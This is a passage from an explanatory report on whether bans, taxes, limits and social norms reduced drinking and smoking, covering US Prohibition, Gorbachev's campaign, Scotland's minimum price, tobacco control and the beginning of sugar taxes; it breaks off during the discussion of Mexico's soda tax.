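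The ban also favored stronger drinks. A quart of spirits at 45% contains as much alcohol as ten quarts of beer at 4.5%, so a smuggler who switched from beer to whiskey had a tenth of the volume to hide. Americans had drunk enormous quantities of beer before the ban, and a law meant to protect them from a superstimulus pushed many of them toward a more concentrated one. Drinking also moved from saloons, where nearly all the customers were men, to homes, clubs and speakeasies, where women drank too.

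Enforcement varied with local opinion. García-Jimeno quotes a judge in Oklahoma, a dry state, who said nobody could be elected sheriff if voters knew he meant to enforce Prohibition. New York repealed its state enforcement law in 1923. In the South, officers enforced the ban particularly against Black people. Earlier state bans had followed the same pattern, since dry communities hardly needed them and wet ones ignored them. This supports Graham's view that a law works poorly where customs have not already changed.

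Prohibition also cost governments a lot of tax revenue. Before 1920, alcohol taxes provided about 15% of all government revenue, and in 1914 the federal government got 35% of its revenue from brewing and distilling. The loss was bearable in the prosperous 1920s but painful in the Depression. Some of the richest Americans financed the campaign for repeal, partly because they expected alcohol taxes to reduce the pressure for higher taxes on income and inheritance.

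Public opinion turned against Prohibition quickly. García-Jimeno compared alcohol referendums in the 1910s and 1920s and found that the anti-Prohibition vote rose by about 30 percentage points in the Northeast, 20 in the Midwest and West, and 10 in the South. John D. Rockefeller Jr., once a committed supporter of the ban, concluded that it had increased both drinking and crime.

In the published version of his study, García-Jimeno (2016) models this change as learning. In his model, people's moral views about alcohol hardly change, but they revise their beliefs about how much crime a ban will cause. Both the views and the beliefs influence how strictly a city enforces the ban. Strict enforcement can increase violence by driving out the more peaceful sellers and leaving the trade to people who settle disputes with guns. Residents see how many murders there are, update their beliefs, and choose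 a new level of enforcement.

García-Jimeno fitted the model to data on police enforcement, crime and alcohol laws in American cities. He estimates that enforcing Prohibition raised the homicide rate by 15%, and that the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its former size as cities learned this and relaxed enforcement. The model explains why support for Prohibition could collapse even if few people changed their minds about the morality of drinking. In his earlier draft, he also found that almost everyone was at first very optimistic about the ban's effects, including many people who disliked it.

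Learning about crime cannot be the whole explanation. New York gave up enforcement before the rise in crime had peaked, because many of its voters had opposed the ban from the start. The estimate for homicide is also uncertain. Jacks and colleagues cite research by Owens that found Prohibition mainly changed the ages of homicide victims.

### The Soviet campaign of 1985–88

Mikhail Gorbachev launched an anti-alcohol campaign in 1985, two months after he became the Soviet leader. *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality* describes how the government cut alcohol production, closed outlets, shortened sales hours and banned alcohol in workplaces. The government also raised prices by 25% in 1985 alone and set up a national sobriety society to mobilize the public. These limits were extreme but fell short of full prohibition, because people could still buy alcohol legally.

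Estimated consumption, including illegal alcohol, fell by about 25% between 1984 and 1987, and the age-adjusted rate of male deaths from circulatory disease fell by 9%. The campaign coincided with Gorbachev's political reforms, but evidence from Belarus suggests that any optimism the reforms created is unlikely to explain the improvement in health. *Contribution of alcohol in accident related mortality in Belarus* separates deaths from accidents and injuries by whether the victim had alcohol in the blood. Deaths with alcohol fell by 37.9%, while deaths without it, which greater optimism should also have reduced, barely changed.

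The state effectively abandoned the campaign as the leadership turned to other problems. Consumption then rose by about 36% between 1987 and 1993, returning almost exactly to its level before the earlier 25% fall.

Deaths in Russia rose by 40% between 1990 and 1994. Many researchers blame the shock of the Soviet collapse, but Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller argue in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the increase. The additional deaths were mainly from alcohol-related causes and among working-age men, who drank the most. The regions where the campaign had reduced drinking and deaths the most later saw the largest increases in deaths, as one would expect if the end of the campaign were to blame.

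Part of the surge may have been postponed deaths. A heavy drinker the campaign kept alive in 1986 was still at high risk in 1992, especially if he had started drinking again. If so, the campaign gave many men only a few more years of life.

The economic explanation is still plausible, because the two causes arrived together. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how the state gave up its controls on alcohol almost overnight and kiosks filled with cheap drink, just as people were losing their jobs and inflation was destroying their wages. Despair may have led people to drink more, and cheap alcohol made it easy. Comparing regions helps separate the two causes only if the regions where the campaign had worked best were not also those hit hardest by the economic shock.

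Deaths among men in Russia and Belarus later fell substantially, and their governments had introduced new alcohol measures by then. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* questions whether the measures were responsible, because alcohol-related deaths began to fall before the main ones took effect. A government can easily get credit for a decline that had already begun, as with cirrhosis in America, which was falling before 1920.

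### The limits that lasted

After repeal, American states and counties chose their own rules. Some states took over the distribution of alcohol, while others licensed and regulated private sellers. A state that runs the trade can set high prices without a separate tax. It has no shareholders pressing it to sell more, though it may want to do so to raise revenue. Both systems gave governments back the revenue they had lost under Prohibition.

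Taxes and age limits can work, but people can avoid them by crossing a border. Jacks and colleagues cite research showing that when one American state lowered its drinking age, teenage traffic deaths could rise substantially in neighboring states. They also cite a study showing that more Swedish workers missed work after Finland cut its alcohol taxes. Both results suggest that the original limits had been preventing some harm, and that how well a government's limits work depends partly on what its neighbors do.

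Estimates of how strongly drinkers respond to price vary widely. Dills and Miron report price elasticities from almost zero for some groups to well beyond −1 overall. They also report some evidence that the heaviest drinkers hardly respond. If heavy drinkers everywhere responded so little, higher prices would mostly take their money without improving their health. Scotland has tested this with a policy aimed at the cheap alcohol that heavy drinkers tend to buy.

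### Scotland's minimum price

Since May 1, 2018, Scotland has prohibited shops and bars from selling alcohol below a minimum price, initially 50 pence per unit. A unit is 10 milliliters of pure alcohol, so a 700-milliliter bottle of vodka at 37.5% contains 26.25 units and had to cost at least £13.13. A £30 bottle of malt whisky was unaffected. Retailers can absorb a tax to keep vodka cheap, but they can't legally sell it below the minimum price. *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* cites an estimate that 47% of the alcohol sold in Scottish shops in 2017 cost less than 50 pence per unit.

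Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, used monthly figures for deaths and hospital stays caused entirely by alcohol, from January 2012 to December 2020, to estimate how the Scottish figures would have developed without the price floor. They based the estimate on earlier trends, seasonal patterns and the figures for England, which had no price floor, and adjusted for how strict each country's COVID-19 restrictions were.

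Deaths were 13.4% lower than this counterfactual (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 18.4%), or about 156 fewer a year in a country of 5.5 million. Hospital stays were 4.1% lower, but the confidence interval just includes zero. The fall in deaths was concentrated in the poorest 40% of areas, where rates of alcohol-related death had been highest.

Alcohol sales had fallen by only 3%, so the effect on deaths looks surprisingly large. It makes more sense if heavy drinkers accounted for most of the reduction. If they bought a third of all alcohol and nobody else cut down, a 3% fall in total sales would mean a 9% fall in their purchases. Other studies found that households that had bought the most alcohol made the largest cuts. Deaths from liver disease can fall soon after heavy drinkers cut down, because the liver can partly recover.

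Hospital stays for short-term harms such as acute intoxication, however, rose by an estimated 9.9%, although the uncertainty interval runs from a 1.1% fall to a 22% rise. One possible reason is that some people spent less on food or drank more on fewer occasions, but the figures cannot show this.

The pandemic is a more serious problem. From late 2019, alcohol deaths in both Scotland and England rose to their highest levels in the study period. The estimated benefit therefore means Scotland's deaths rose less than they otherwise would have, and it depends on England remaining a good comparison while the pandemic disrupted drinking in both countries. Wyper and colleagues planned a separate analysis without the pandemic months to check this. The Scottish Government, which introduced the policy, funded the study, but the researchers published their analysis plan beforehand.

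Even a mild measure can take years to introduce. Scotland's government proposed its alcohol strategy in 2009 and parliament passed the minimum price law in 2012, but a legal challenge delayed it until the UK Supreme Court ruled in late 2017. Inflation also erodes a fixed minimum price, so a government has to keep raising it. *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* models a minimum of 65 pence per unit. Other places moved faster once Scotland had acted. According to *An evaluation of the impact of a national Minimum Unit Price*, Australia's Northern Territory adopted a minimum price in 2018, Wales in 2020 and Ireland in 2022.

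### Bans against limits

Bans reduce drinking far more than a price floor does. Miron and Zwiebel estimate that even late in Prohibition, Americans were drinking 30–40% less than before it, while sales fell by 3% under Scotland's price floor. The common claim that Prohibition did not reduce drinking is therefore wrong. The better objections are that it made the remaining alcohol more dangerous, probably increased violence, and lost public support within 14 years. It is less clear than Prohibition's reputation suggests whether these problems outweighed the lives it saved, including those of infants.

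Limits are easier to keep in place than bans. Most drinkers tolerate them, sellers want to keep their licenses, and governments that tax alcohol want to keep the revenue. *Connecting Methods to Policy* cites the World Health Organization's judgment that taxes and minimum prices are among the most cost-effective ways to reduce harm from alcohol. But limits may last partly because they require so little of people. In 2021, the UK recorded its highest number of deaths from alcohol-specific causes, although licensing, taxes and age limits were long established.

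The Soviet campaign also shows that severe limits can collapse, as bans do, if they depend on leaders who turn their attention elsewhere. Bans can last where residents want them, as they did in the hundreds of American counties that stayed dry after 1933. But infant deaths rose in dry counties next to wet ones, so even local bans with public support did not prevent all of the harm.

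## How did smoking fall, and which measures did the work?

The United States never banned cigarettes nationwide, yet the share of adults who smoke them fell from 42.4% in 1965 to about 9% in 2025. News that smoking causes cancer probably started the decline, since sales began falling before most anti-smoking laws existed. Since the 1990s, higher prices seem to have reduced smoking more than any other measure, though part of the decline that researchers attribute to prices may be due to social disapproval. Nicotine use has fallen less than smoking because many users now vape.

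### From 54 cigarettes a year to 4,345 and back

In 1900 Americans smoked 54 cigarettes per adult, about one a week. By 1963 they smoked 4,345, about twelve a day, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999). New blends and curing processes had made the smoke easy to inhale, factories mass-produced cigarettes, and the safety match let people light them anywhere. From the 1920s companies also advertised to women. Lung cancer deaths followed decades later, rising from 4.9 per 100,000 American men in 1930 to 75.6 in 1990.

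In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain published case-control studies showing that lung cancer patients were much more likely to have smoked heavily than similar people without the disease. Cigarette sales dipped in the early 1950s and then recovered. In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, reviewed about 7,000 articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Consumption per adult has never returned to its 1963 level.

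The restrictions came later and in stages. In the late 1960s, federal regulators applied the Fairness Doctrine, a rule about balance in broadcasting, to cigarette advertising, so stations had to carry anti-smoking messages too. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, which also ended the stations' duty to broadcast those messages. Few places limited indoor smoking in 1964. *Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact* (Farrelly, Chaloupka and colleagues, 2017) reports that by January 2015, 65% of Americans lived in communities that banned smoking in workplaces, and 49% lived in communities that also banned it in restaurants and bars.

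In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled lawsuits with 46 states for $206 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The agreement created a foundation for anti-smoking education but did not require the states to spend any of the settlement money on preventing smoking. The companies raised cigarette prices to pay for the settlement, so smokers bore much of the cost.

Most of the fall in sales up to the late 1990s came from fewer people smoking. Sales per smoker fell only from roughly 28 cigarettes a day in 1963 to roughly 25 in 1998. Between the mid-1960s and 1997, the share of adults who smoked fell by 17.7 percentage points, while the share who had never smoked rose by 11 points, from 44% to 55%. So young people who never started account for more of the change than smokers who quit, although early deaths among smokers also reduced the share who smoked.

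The decline stalled between 1990 and 1997, when adult smoking hardly changed and smoking among high school seniors rose. It has since resumed. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) found that 9.9% of adults smoked cigarettes in 2024, the first figure below 10%. Fewer than half of the people selected for the survey took part, so the true figure may be higher if smokers were less willing to answer. Preliminary results put the rate at 9.1% in 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026).

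By then the Trump administration had eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health and its national advertising campaign (Stobbe, 2026, *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*). Smoking still fell, but one year is too short to judge the cuts' effect, especially on how many young people start.

### How SimSmoke divides the credit

To estimate what smoking rates would have been without tobacco control policies, researchers often use SimSmoke, a computer simulation adapted to more than 25 countries. Levy, Yuan and Li (2018), in *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model of smokeless tobacco*, began with the American population of 1993, grouped by age, sex and tobacco use. For each later year, the simulation adds births and migrants, subtracts deaths, and has some people start smoking, quit or relapse. Unless policy changes, people of a given age and sex keep starting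 and quitting at their original rates.

Each new policy lowers smoking by a fixed percentage when it takes effect and usually changes the rates of starting or quitting afterward. These percentages come from earlier research. A 10% rise in price reduces the share of people who smoke by 4% among those under 18, but by only 1% among those aged 35 to 64. A well-enforced ban on smoking in all indoor workplaces reduces the share who smoke by 6%, and a heavily publicized media campaign reduces it by 6.5%. If two policies apply together, the second policy's percentage applies to the smokers who remain after the first.

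In the simulation, the share of men who smoked cigarettes but did not use smokeless tobacco fell from 25.6% in 1993 to 13.6% in 2017. Levy and colleagues then reran it with every policy held at its 1993 level. Smoking still declined, as smokers quit or died and fewer young people replaced them, but only to 20.9%. Policies introduced after 1993 therefore account for 7.3 points of the 12-point fall, or about 61%. The results for women are similar.

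To compare the policies, the researchers ran the simulation with one policy changing at a time. With no new policy, 20.9% of men smoked in the simulation. Higher prices alone lowered this to 15.8%, smoke-free laws alone to 20.0%, and media campaigns alone to 20.8%. Price accounted for 71% of the sum of the separate effects, smoke-free laws for 11%, help with quitting for 10%, and media campaigns for just under 2%.

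These shares describe what changed after 1993, not which measures work best. The broadcast advertising ban was already in place, so it could add nothing. State spending on campaigns rose only from a low level to a moderate one, which partly explains the campaigns' small share. "Price" covers all retail price increases, including those the companies made after the 1998 settlement, not only taxes.

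The simulation matches surveys fairly well for adults overall. It estimated that 14.2% of men smoked in 2015, compared with 14.9% in the survey. It was much less accurate for young adults. Among men aged 18 to 24, smoking fell by 18.7% in the simulation between 1993 and 2002 but rose by 5.4% in the survey. Between 2011 and 2015, it fell by 1.0% in the simulation and 16.7% in the survey.

SimSmoke has no separate measure of norms, so it cannot show how much they contributed. If a smoking ban makes smoking look less normal and some people quit for that reason, their quitting is included in the percentage assigned to the ban. If disapproval grew after 1993 for reasons unrelated to policy, the simulation leaves it out. And if disapproval leads both to higher taxes and to less smoking, the price percentages, which come from other studies, may include some of the effect of disapproval.

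### Brazil's wider mix of measures

Brazil cut smoking faster than the United States. *The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* (Levy, de Almeida and Szklo, 2012) estimated that smoking in Brazil fell from 35.4% of adults in 1989 to 16.8% in 2010, and that it would have fallen only to 31.0% without new policies. On that estimate, policy explains 14.2 percentage points of the 18.6-point fall, or about three quarters. Cigarettes cost 2.3 times as much in 2010 as in 1989 after inflation, and from 2001 graphic warnings covered the entire back of the pack.

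Price accounted for a smaller share of the fall in smoking in Brazil than in the United States because Brazil changed more of its other policies at the same time.

| Measure | Share of policy effect, United States, 1993–2017 | Share of policy effect, Brazil, 1989–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | 71% | 48% |
| Smoke-free laws | 11% | 14% |
| Help with quitting | 10% | 10% |
| Marketing restrictions | about 1% | 14% |
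| Health warnings | 0% | 8% |
| Media campaigns | about 2% | 6% |
| Limits on sales to minors | about 6% | under 1% |

The Brazilian figures are rough because the researchers had to use quitting rates from the Netherlands and relapse rates from the United States, and they took most of their estimates of policy effects from studies of rich countries. When they varied those effects within plausible limits, the estimated smoking rate for 2010 ranged from 10.5% to 22.2%.

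The simulation matched Brazil's 2008 survey almost exactly for adults overall, but only because its errors canceled out. It underestimated the decline among people aged 18 to 24 and overestimated it among those aged 45 to 64. The accurate total therefore does not show that the simulation correctly estimated each policy's effect. Levy and colleagues suggest that Brazil's warnings, which the government had tested on young people, may have worked better than they assumed. They also acknowledge evidence that policies reinforce one another by changing social norms, an effect the simulation does not include.

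### Was it the price or the disapproval?

The share of American high school seniors who smoked fell from 36.5% in 1997 to about 23% in the mid-2000s, as cigarettes became more expensive. In *Youth Smoking, Cigarette Prices, and Anti-Smoking Sentiment* (2006), DeCicca, Kenkel and colleagues doubted that price kept many teenagers from smoking. Between 1921 and 1952, tobacco-growing states taxed cigarettes about as much as other states did, but once the public began to worry about health, the other states became much more likely to raise their taxes. Teenagers in tobacco states therefore had cheaper cigarettes and also lived among people who minded smoking less, which makes it hard to separate the effect of price from the effect of attitudes.

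To separate the two influences, DeCicca and colleagues gave each state a score for anti-smoking sentiment, based on survey answers to nine questions, such as whether people allowed smoking in their own homes. Kentucky had the lowest score and Utah the highest. They then compared smoking among thousands of young people across the states in 1992 and again in 2000.

Without the sentiment score, a 10% higher price was associated with 5 to 7.5% fewer young smokers, much as earlier studies had found. With the score included, the estimates ranged from about 1% fewer to about 1% more, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Price still seemed to affect how much young smokers smoked. In 2000, a 10% higher price was associated with about 5 to 7% fewer cigarettes per young smoker.

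If this is right, SimSmoke overstates the effect of price on young people, the group for which it assumes the largest effect. But smokers seldom call for limits on smoking, so a state with few smokers will get a high sentiment score, whatever the reason it has so few. DeCicca and colleagues warn that they may not have isolated the effect of sentiment.

Alamar and Glantz (2006), in *Effect of increased social unacceptability of cigarette smoking*, found that social disapproval and price independently affected total cigarette consumption. They measured disapproval with an index of people's views on where smoking should be allowed. A 1% change in the index had about the same effect as a 1% change in price. They calculated that if the average American came to see smoking more as Californians did, consumption would fall by 15%, as much as it would after a tax increase of $1.17.

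These studies have similar findings about norms but conflicting ones about price, perhaps because they measured different things. A pack-a-day smoker pays a new cigarette tax every day, while a 15-year-old who occasionally gets a cigarette from a friend hardly pays it and may care far more about what the friend thinks.

Advertising can try to change norms directly. UCSF (2009) describes research linking young adults' attitudes toward the tobacco industry to their smoking. One of the researchers, Stanton Glantz, considers advertisements that expose the industry hugely successful. But smoking could also affect attitudes, since people who have quit may find it easier to think badly of the companies.

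### Do people quit together?

If norms work through the people a smoker knows, quitting should spread through friendships and marriages. In *The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network*, Christakis and Fowler (2008) looked for this pattern in data from 1971 to 2003 on 12,067 people connected with the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running Massachusetts health study that had recorded participants' relatives and friends.

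A person's chance of smoking fell by 67% when their spouse quit, 36% when a friend did, 34% when a coworker at a small firm did, and 25% when a sibling did. An immediate neighbor's quitting had no detectable effect. Groups of connected smokers stayed about the same size even as smoking became rarer, which suggests that whole groups quit at around the same time. The people who kept smoking moved toward the edges of the network.

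The same pattern could arise because people choose friends who resemble them, or because something else, such as a new smoking ban at work, affected both friends. Christakis and Fowler allowed for each person's earlier smoking and looked at who had named whom as a friend. If Ann names Beth but Beth does not name Ann, Beth should influence Ann more than Ann influences Beth, whereas a ban at work should affect both equally. A person's chance of smoking fell by 36% when a friend they had named quit. When the person who quit had named them but they had not named that person, it fell by only 15%, which was not statistically significant.

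The two effects in that comparison may not differ, since the confidence interval runs from 12 to 55% for the larger and from −35 to 50% for the smaller. The economists Cohen-Cole and Fletcher applied similar methods to teenagers and found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to spread between friends. The statisticians Shalizi and Thomas showed that data of this kind generally cannot separate influence from unmeasured similarities. The Framingham records are good evidence that people quit in clusters, but much weaker evidence that one person's quitting causes another's.

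The pattern was strongest among educated people. Between friends who had both spent at least a year in college, one friend's quitting was associated with a 61% lower chance that the other smoked. The link was not statistically significant if either friend had no college education. Like temperance, the norm against smoking has had the least effect among people whose friends do not share it, which may help explain why smoking is now more common among people with less education. Agaku found that in 2024, 2.9% of adults who had been to graduate school smoked cigarettes, compared with 28.7% of those whose highest qualification was a GED, a high school equivalency certificate.

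### Did customs change before the laws?

Graham argued that anti-smoking laws could not have passed until customs had changed. The order of events in the United States partly supports him. Consumption per adult peaked in 1963, eight years before the broadcast advertising ban and long before most people worked in smoke-free buildings. State taxes also followed public concern. Farrelly and colleagues say that public education and changing norms made it easier to pass both higher taxes and smoke-free laws. Similarly, in Malaysia, *The Support for Smoke Free Policy* found that people who tolerated cigarette smoke were less likely to support a smoke-free policy.

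But the government helped change American customs. A government committee announced that smoking causes cancer, and a federal broadcasting rule put the message on television. Neither measure restricted smoking, so they partly fit Graham's account, but they show that a government can start to change a custom before it is ready to impose restrictions.

Brazil began by raising the price of cigarettes. The real price had doubled by 1998, whereas the government's education programs started only in 1996 and graphic warnings in 2001. In surveys, smoking prevalence fell from 34.8% in 1989 to 22.4% in 2003. Nobody measured Brazilian attitudes to smoking well enough to rule out that they changed first, but a tax does not depend on such a change, because smokers pay it whether or not they feel ashamed.

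Laws can also change customs. Thailand has stricter tobacco policies than Malaysia, and Thai smokers are more likely than Malaysian smokers to worry about harming others and to support smoke-free rules. In the United States, as smoke-free public places became normal, more and more families banned smoking in their homes and cars, usually without a law requiring it. In the 1990s, only 12.5% of adult smokers with children kept their homes smoke-free.

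Stricter laws do not always make smokers perceive more social disapproval. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* covers daily smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. The share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose from 82.9% in 2002 to 86.9% in 2006–07, then fell to 78.3% by 2013–15, although Britain and Australia introduced major new restrictions in those later years. Perhaps the smokers who minded disapproval most had already quit.

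Graham is therefore right about how the American decline began, but his claim doesn't hold as a general rule. Indoor smoking bans probably need public support, because inspectors can't watch every restaurant, but taxes need much less.

### The disputed effect of the tobacco treaty

Governments have also tried to spread these measures through international law. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, commits its members to policies such as higher taxes, advertising bans, health warnings and smoke-free public places. By 2019, 181 countries had joined.

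*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence that the treaty, adopted in 2003, made global cigarette consumption fall faster. The study used figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. Consumption per adult worldwide had been falling since about 1985. One analysis tested whether that trend changed after 2003, and another compared actual consumption with a prediction of what each country would have consumed without the treaty, based on its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development.

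The average combines opposite results for rich and poorer countries. By 2013 adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, while adults in poorer countries were smoking over 500 more. Rising incomes had made cigarettes more affordable in poorer countries. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that companies moved their marketing and lobbying there as rich countries tightened their rules. If so, the treaty may have done some harm.

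Hoffman and colleagues accept that the recommended measures work where governments carry them out, citing *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, a review of 128 studies by Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018). They doubt whether signing a treaty makes governments carry out the measures.

Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They counted smokers under 25 in 170 countries, leaving out China, where state-owned companies sell most of the tobacco, and compared the ten years after each country ratified the treaty with its earlier trend. They estimated 24 million fewer young smokers than if the earlier trends had continued. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the true effect could be tiny.

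Hoffman and colleagues' analysis of trends gave the same global result without China, so the choice of countries does not explain the disagreement. The studies differ more in what they measured, since young people could stop taking up smoking while older smokers bought as many cigarettes as ever. They also extended the earlier trends differently. Paraje and colleagues allowed the trends to curve, and found that the decline in young people's smoking slowed in rich countries after ratification, whereas Hoffman and colleagues had found consumption there falling faster. The treaty's effect remains uncertain because the estimates depend so much on how researchers extend the trends.

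The evidence on taxes is more consistent. In the 23 countries that also raised taxes substantially, smoking among young people was 21.8% below the earlier trend after ten years, compared with 7.1% in the others. Governments that raise taxes probably do other things to reduce smoking too, so taxes may not explain the whole gap. Tax increases are politically difficult. EU member states failed to agree on tobacco tax reform in November 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

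Population growth has hidden much of the world's progress against smoking. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* notes that the number of smokers rose from 720 million in 1980 to almost one billion in 2012, even though a smaller share of people smoked every day. But in October 2025 the World Health Organization estimated that the number of people using any form of tobacco had fallen from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, or about one adult in five.

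### Filters and "light" cigarettes

Cigarette makers responded to the cancer studies much faster than governments did. The US government issued its first major report on smoking, the Surgeon General's, in 1964. *Consumption of Tobacco Products in the United States*, a chapter of that report, shows that filter tips had already risen from 1.3% of American cigarette output in 1952 to 27.6% in 1956 and 54.6% in 1962. Consumption per adult was still rising during this period. Worried smokers could switch to filters and feel that they had done something about the risk.

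Filters, and later "light" and low-tar brands, reduced the tar that smoking machines collected. But according to the CDC, many smokers of low-tar cigarettes compensated by smoking more intensely or by covering the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers or lips. Adenocarcinoma also overtook squamous cell carcinoma as the most common kind of lung cancer as cigarettes and the way people smoked them changed.

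Smoke-free laws also gave cigarette companies an opportunity to sell smokeless tobacco. Reynolds American bought a smokeless tobacco company in 2006 and soon introduced Camel Snus, a moist tobacco in small pouches. Altria followed with Marlboro Snus after a similar purchase in 2009. Industry documents show that the companies promoted smokeless tobacco as a way to satisfy cravings where smoking was banned. Among American men aged 35 to 54, the share who used only smokeless tobacco rose from 2.2% in 2002 to 3.4% in 2015.

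However, substitution cannot explain most of the earlier decline in smoking, because most people who gave up cigarettes between 1970 and 1991 gave up tobacco altogether. Smokeless tobacco use hardly changed in those years, while millions of people stopped smoking, and cigar sales fell for most of that time.

### Vapes and pouches

E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, so users inhale the drug without burning tobacco. In 2024, 7.0% of American adults used them, and Agaku found that 18.8% used some kind of tobacco product, counting e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches. That is nearly twice the share who smoked cigarettes, but less than half the share who smoked in 1965. About 6% of adults used only products that do not burn.

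The change is greatest among the young. Of Americans aged 18 to 24, 14.8% vaped and 3.4% smoked cigarettes. In total, 18.6% used some tobacco or nicotine product, almost the same share as among all adults. The norm against smoking seems to apply less to vaping. *Multidimensional analysis of conventional and electronic cigarette consumption among students* found that students who had switched to e-cigarettes, or who used both e-cigarettes and cigarettes, were more likely than smokers to give acceptability in public as a reason.

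Nicotine pouches, which contain no tobacco leaf and sit between the lip and gum, are even less conspicuous. Their growth is hard to measure. The share of adults using smokeless products rose from 2.1% in 2023 to 2.6% in 2024, but the survey did not count pouches in 2023.

Switching completely from cigarettes to e-cigarettes is almost certainly good for a smoker's health, because most of the damage comes from smoke. When Farrelly and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2017, it was still mixed on whether e-cigarettes help people quit. Two years later, Hajek and colleagues published a trial of 886 smokers at British stop-smoking clinics. After a year, 18.0% of those who received e-cigarettes had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of those who received patches, gum or similar products. But among those who had quit, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9% of the other group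 were still using nicotine replacement.

National trends also suggest that vapes replaced some cigarettes. SimSmoke, a simulation that leaves out e-cigarettes, predicted almost none of the fall in young adults' smoking between 2011 and 2015, when vaping was spreading quickly. Levy and colleagues think vaping may explain the speed of the decline. But the simulation had also been wrong about young adults before vaping existed, so its error is only weak evidence that vapes replaced cigarettes.

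The case against vapes and pouches is that they also attract people who would never have smoked. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the new product is. In the simulation, people who use only smokeless tobacco die at 1.15 times the rate of people who have never used tobacco, and smokers at about 2.1 times. Smokeless tobacco thus adds about a seventh as much risk as smoking. On these figures, seven people would have to take up smokeless tobacco to cancel the benefit of one smoker switching to it entirely.

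Nobody can do this calculation reliably for vaping, because nobody has vaped for 40 years. It also leaves out addiction. A 20-year-old who can't get through a lecture without vaping has lost something even if his lungs stay healthy, and a company that keeps him as a customer can keep changing the product. Many people also fail to switch completely. In 2024, about a fifth of American tobacco users used more than one product.

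The response lag therefore depends on whether we measure nicotine use or harm. Smoking, the deadliest way to take nicotine, has fallen by more than three quarters in the United States since 1965. Demand for nicotine has fallen less, and nicotine products change faster than the rules that govern them. In November 2026 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called on Congress to investigate why the administration had let Geek Bar e-cigarettes into the country.

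### Sales bans by year of birth

Some governments now want to phase out cigarette sales with a generational ban, which forbids shops to sell tobacco to anyone born after a set date. The minimum age therefore rises by one year every year. The ban avoids Prohibition's most obvious problem, because no adult who can legally buy cigarettes loses that right.

In 2022, New Zealand passed a law banning tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later, but a new government repealed it in early 2024, before it had prevented any sales. The Maldives introduced a similar ban in November 2025 for people born from 2007 onward. In the United States, Brookline, Massachusetts, has had one since 2021 for people born in 2000 or later, and the state's highest court upheld it in 2024. In November 2024, the British government introduced the Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which proposed a ban starting in 2027 for people born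 in 2009 or later.

No country has had a generational ban long enough to show whether it works. Young people may get cigarettes from older friends, as they do under ordinary age limits. Even if everyone obeyed, the health benefits would come slowly. A ban that starts with people born in 2009 will cover nobody older than 41 in 2050, and in the United States smoking is now most common between the ages of 45 and 64. Most young nicotine users already use vapes, so a ban would also have to cover those, but the British bill applied its birth-year rule only to tobacco.

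## Do sugar taxes, food rules and changed eating norms work?

People can give up cigarettes but not food, so governments have tried to make food less harmful without making it scarce. Taxes on sugary drinks reduce purchases, and taxes that depend on sugar content have also led manufacturers to remove much of the sugar. Evidence that either kind of tax reduces obesity is weak. Bans on trans fats improved health more clearly, partly because hardly anyone missed the ingredient. In the United States, the adult obesity rate has fallen since 2022, as more people have taken drugs that reduce appetite.

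### Taxing the liquid or the sugar

A volume tax charges the same amount for every liter of sweetened drink, so it works mainly by raising the price. A manufacturer that cuts the sugar in a soda from 10 grams per 100 milliliters to 6 still owes the full tax. A tax based on sugar content also gives the manufacturer a reason to use less sugar.

Suppose a government puts a 20% tax on soda. If sellers pass 80% of the tax on to customers, the shelf price rises by 16%, and at a price elasticity of −1.5, purchases fall by about 24%. Now suppose the tax applies only to drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, and a manufacturer cuts its recipe from 10 grams to 4.9 to avoid it. If the price stays the same and customers buy as many bottles as before, they get 51% less sugar from the drink.

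These invented figures are close to real ones. *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases* (Kaplan, White and colleagues, 2024) cites an international review that found average pass-through of 82% and an elasticity of −1.59. Buyers of sugary drinks therefore seem to respond to price more than most smokers do, probably because they can easily switch to water or diet soda.

### Mexico and the American cities

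Mexico introduced a tax on sugary drinks of 1 peso per liter, about 5.5 US cents, in January 2014. Soda prices rose by 11%. According to *Beverages Sales in Mexico*, urban households bought 6% less of the taxed drinks that year and 4% more of the untaxed ones. These figures imply a price elasticity of only about −0.55, but the response grew during the year. *Insights on the Influence of Sugar Taxes on Obesity Prevention Efforts* reports that purchases of taxed drinks had fallen 12% by December, and 17% among the poorest households. Most of the increase in untaxed drinks was bottled water.

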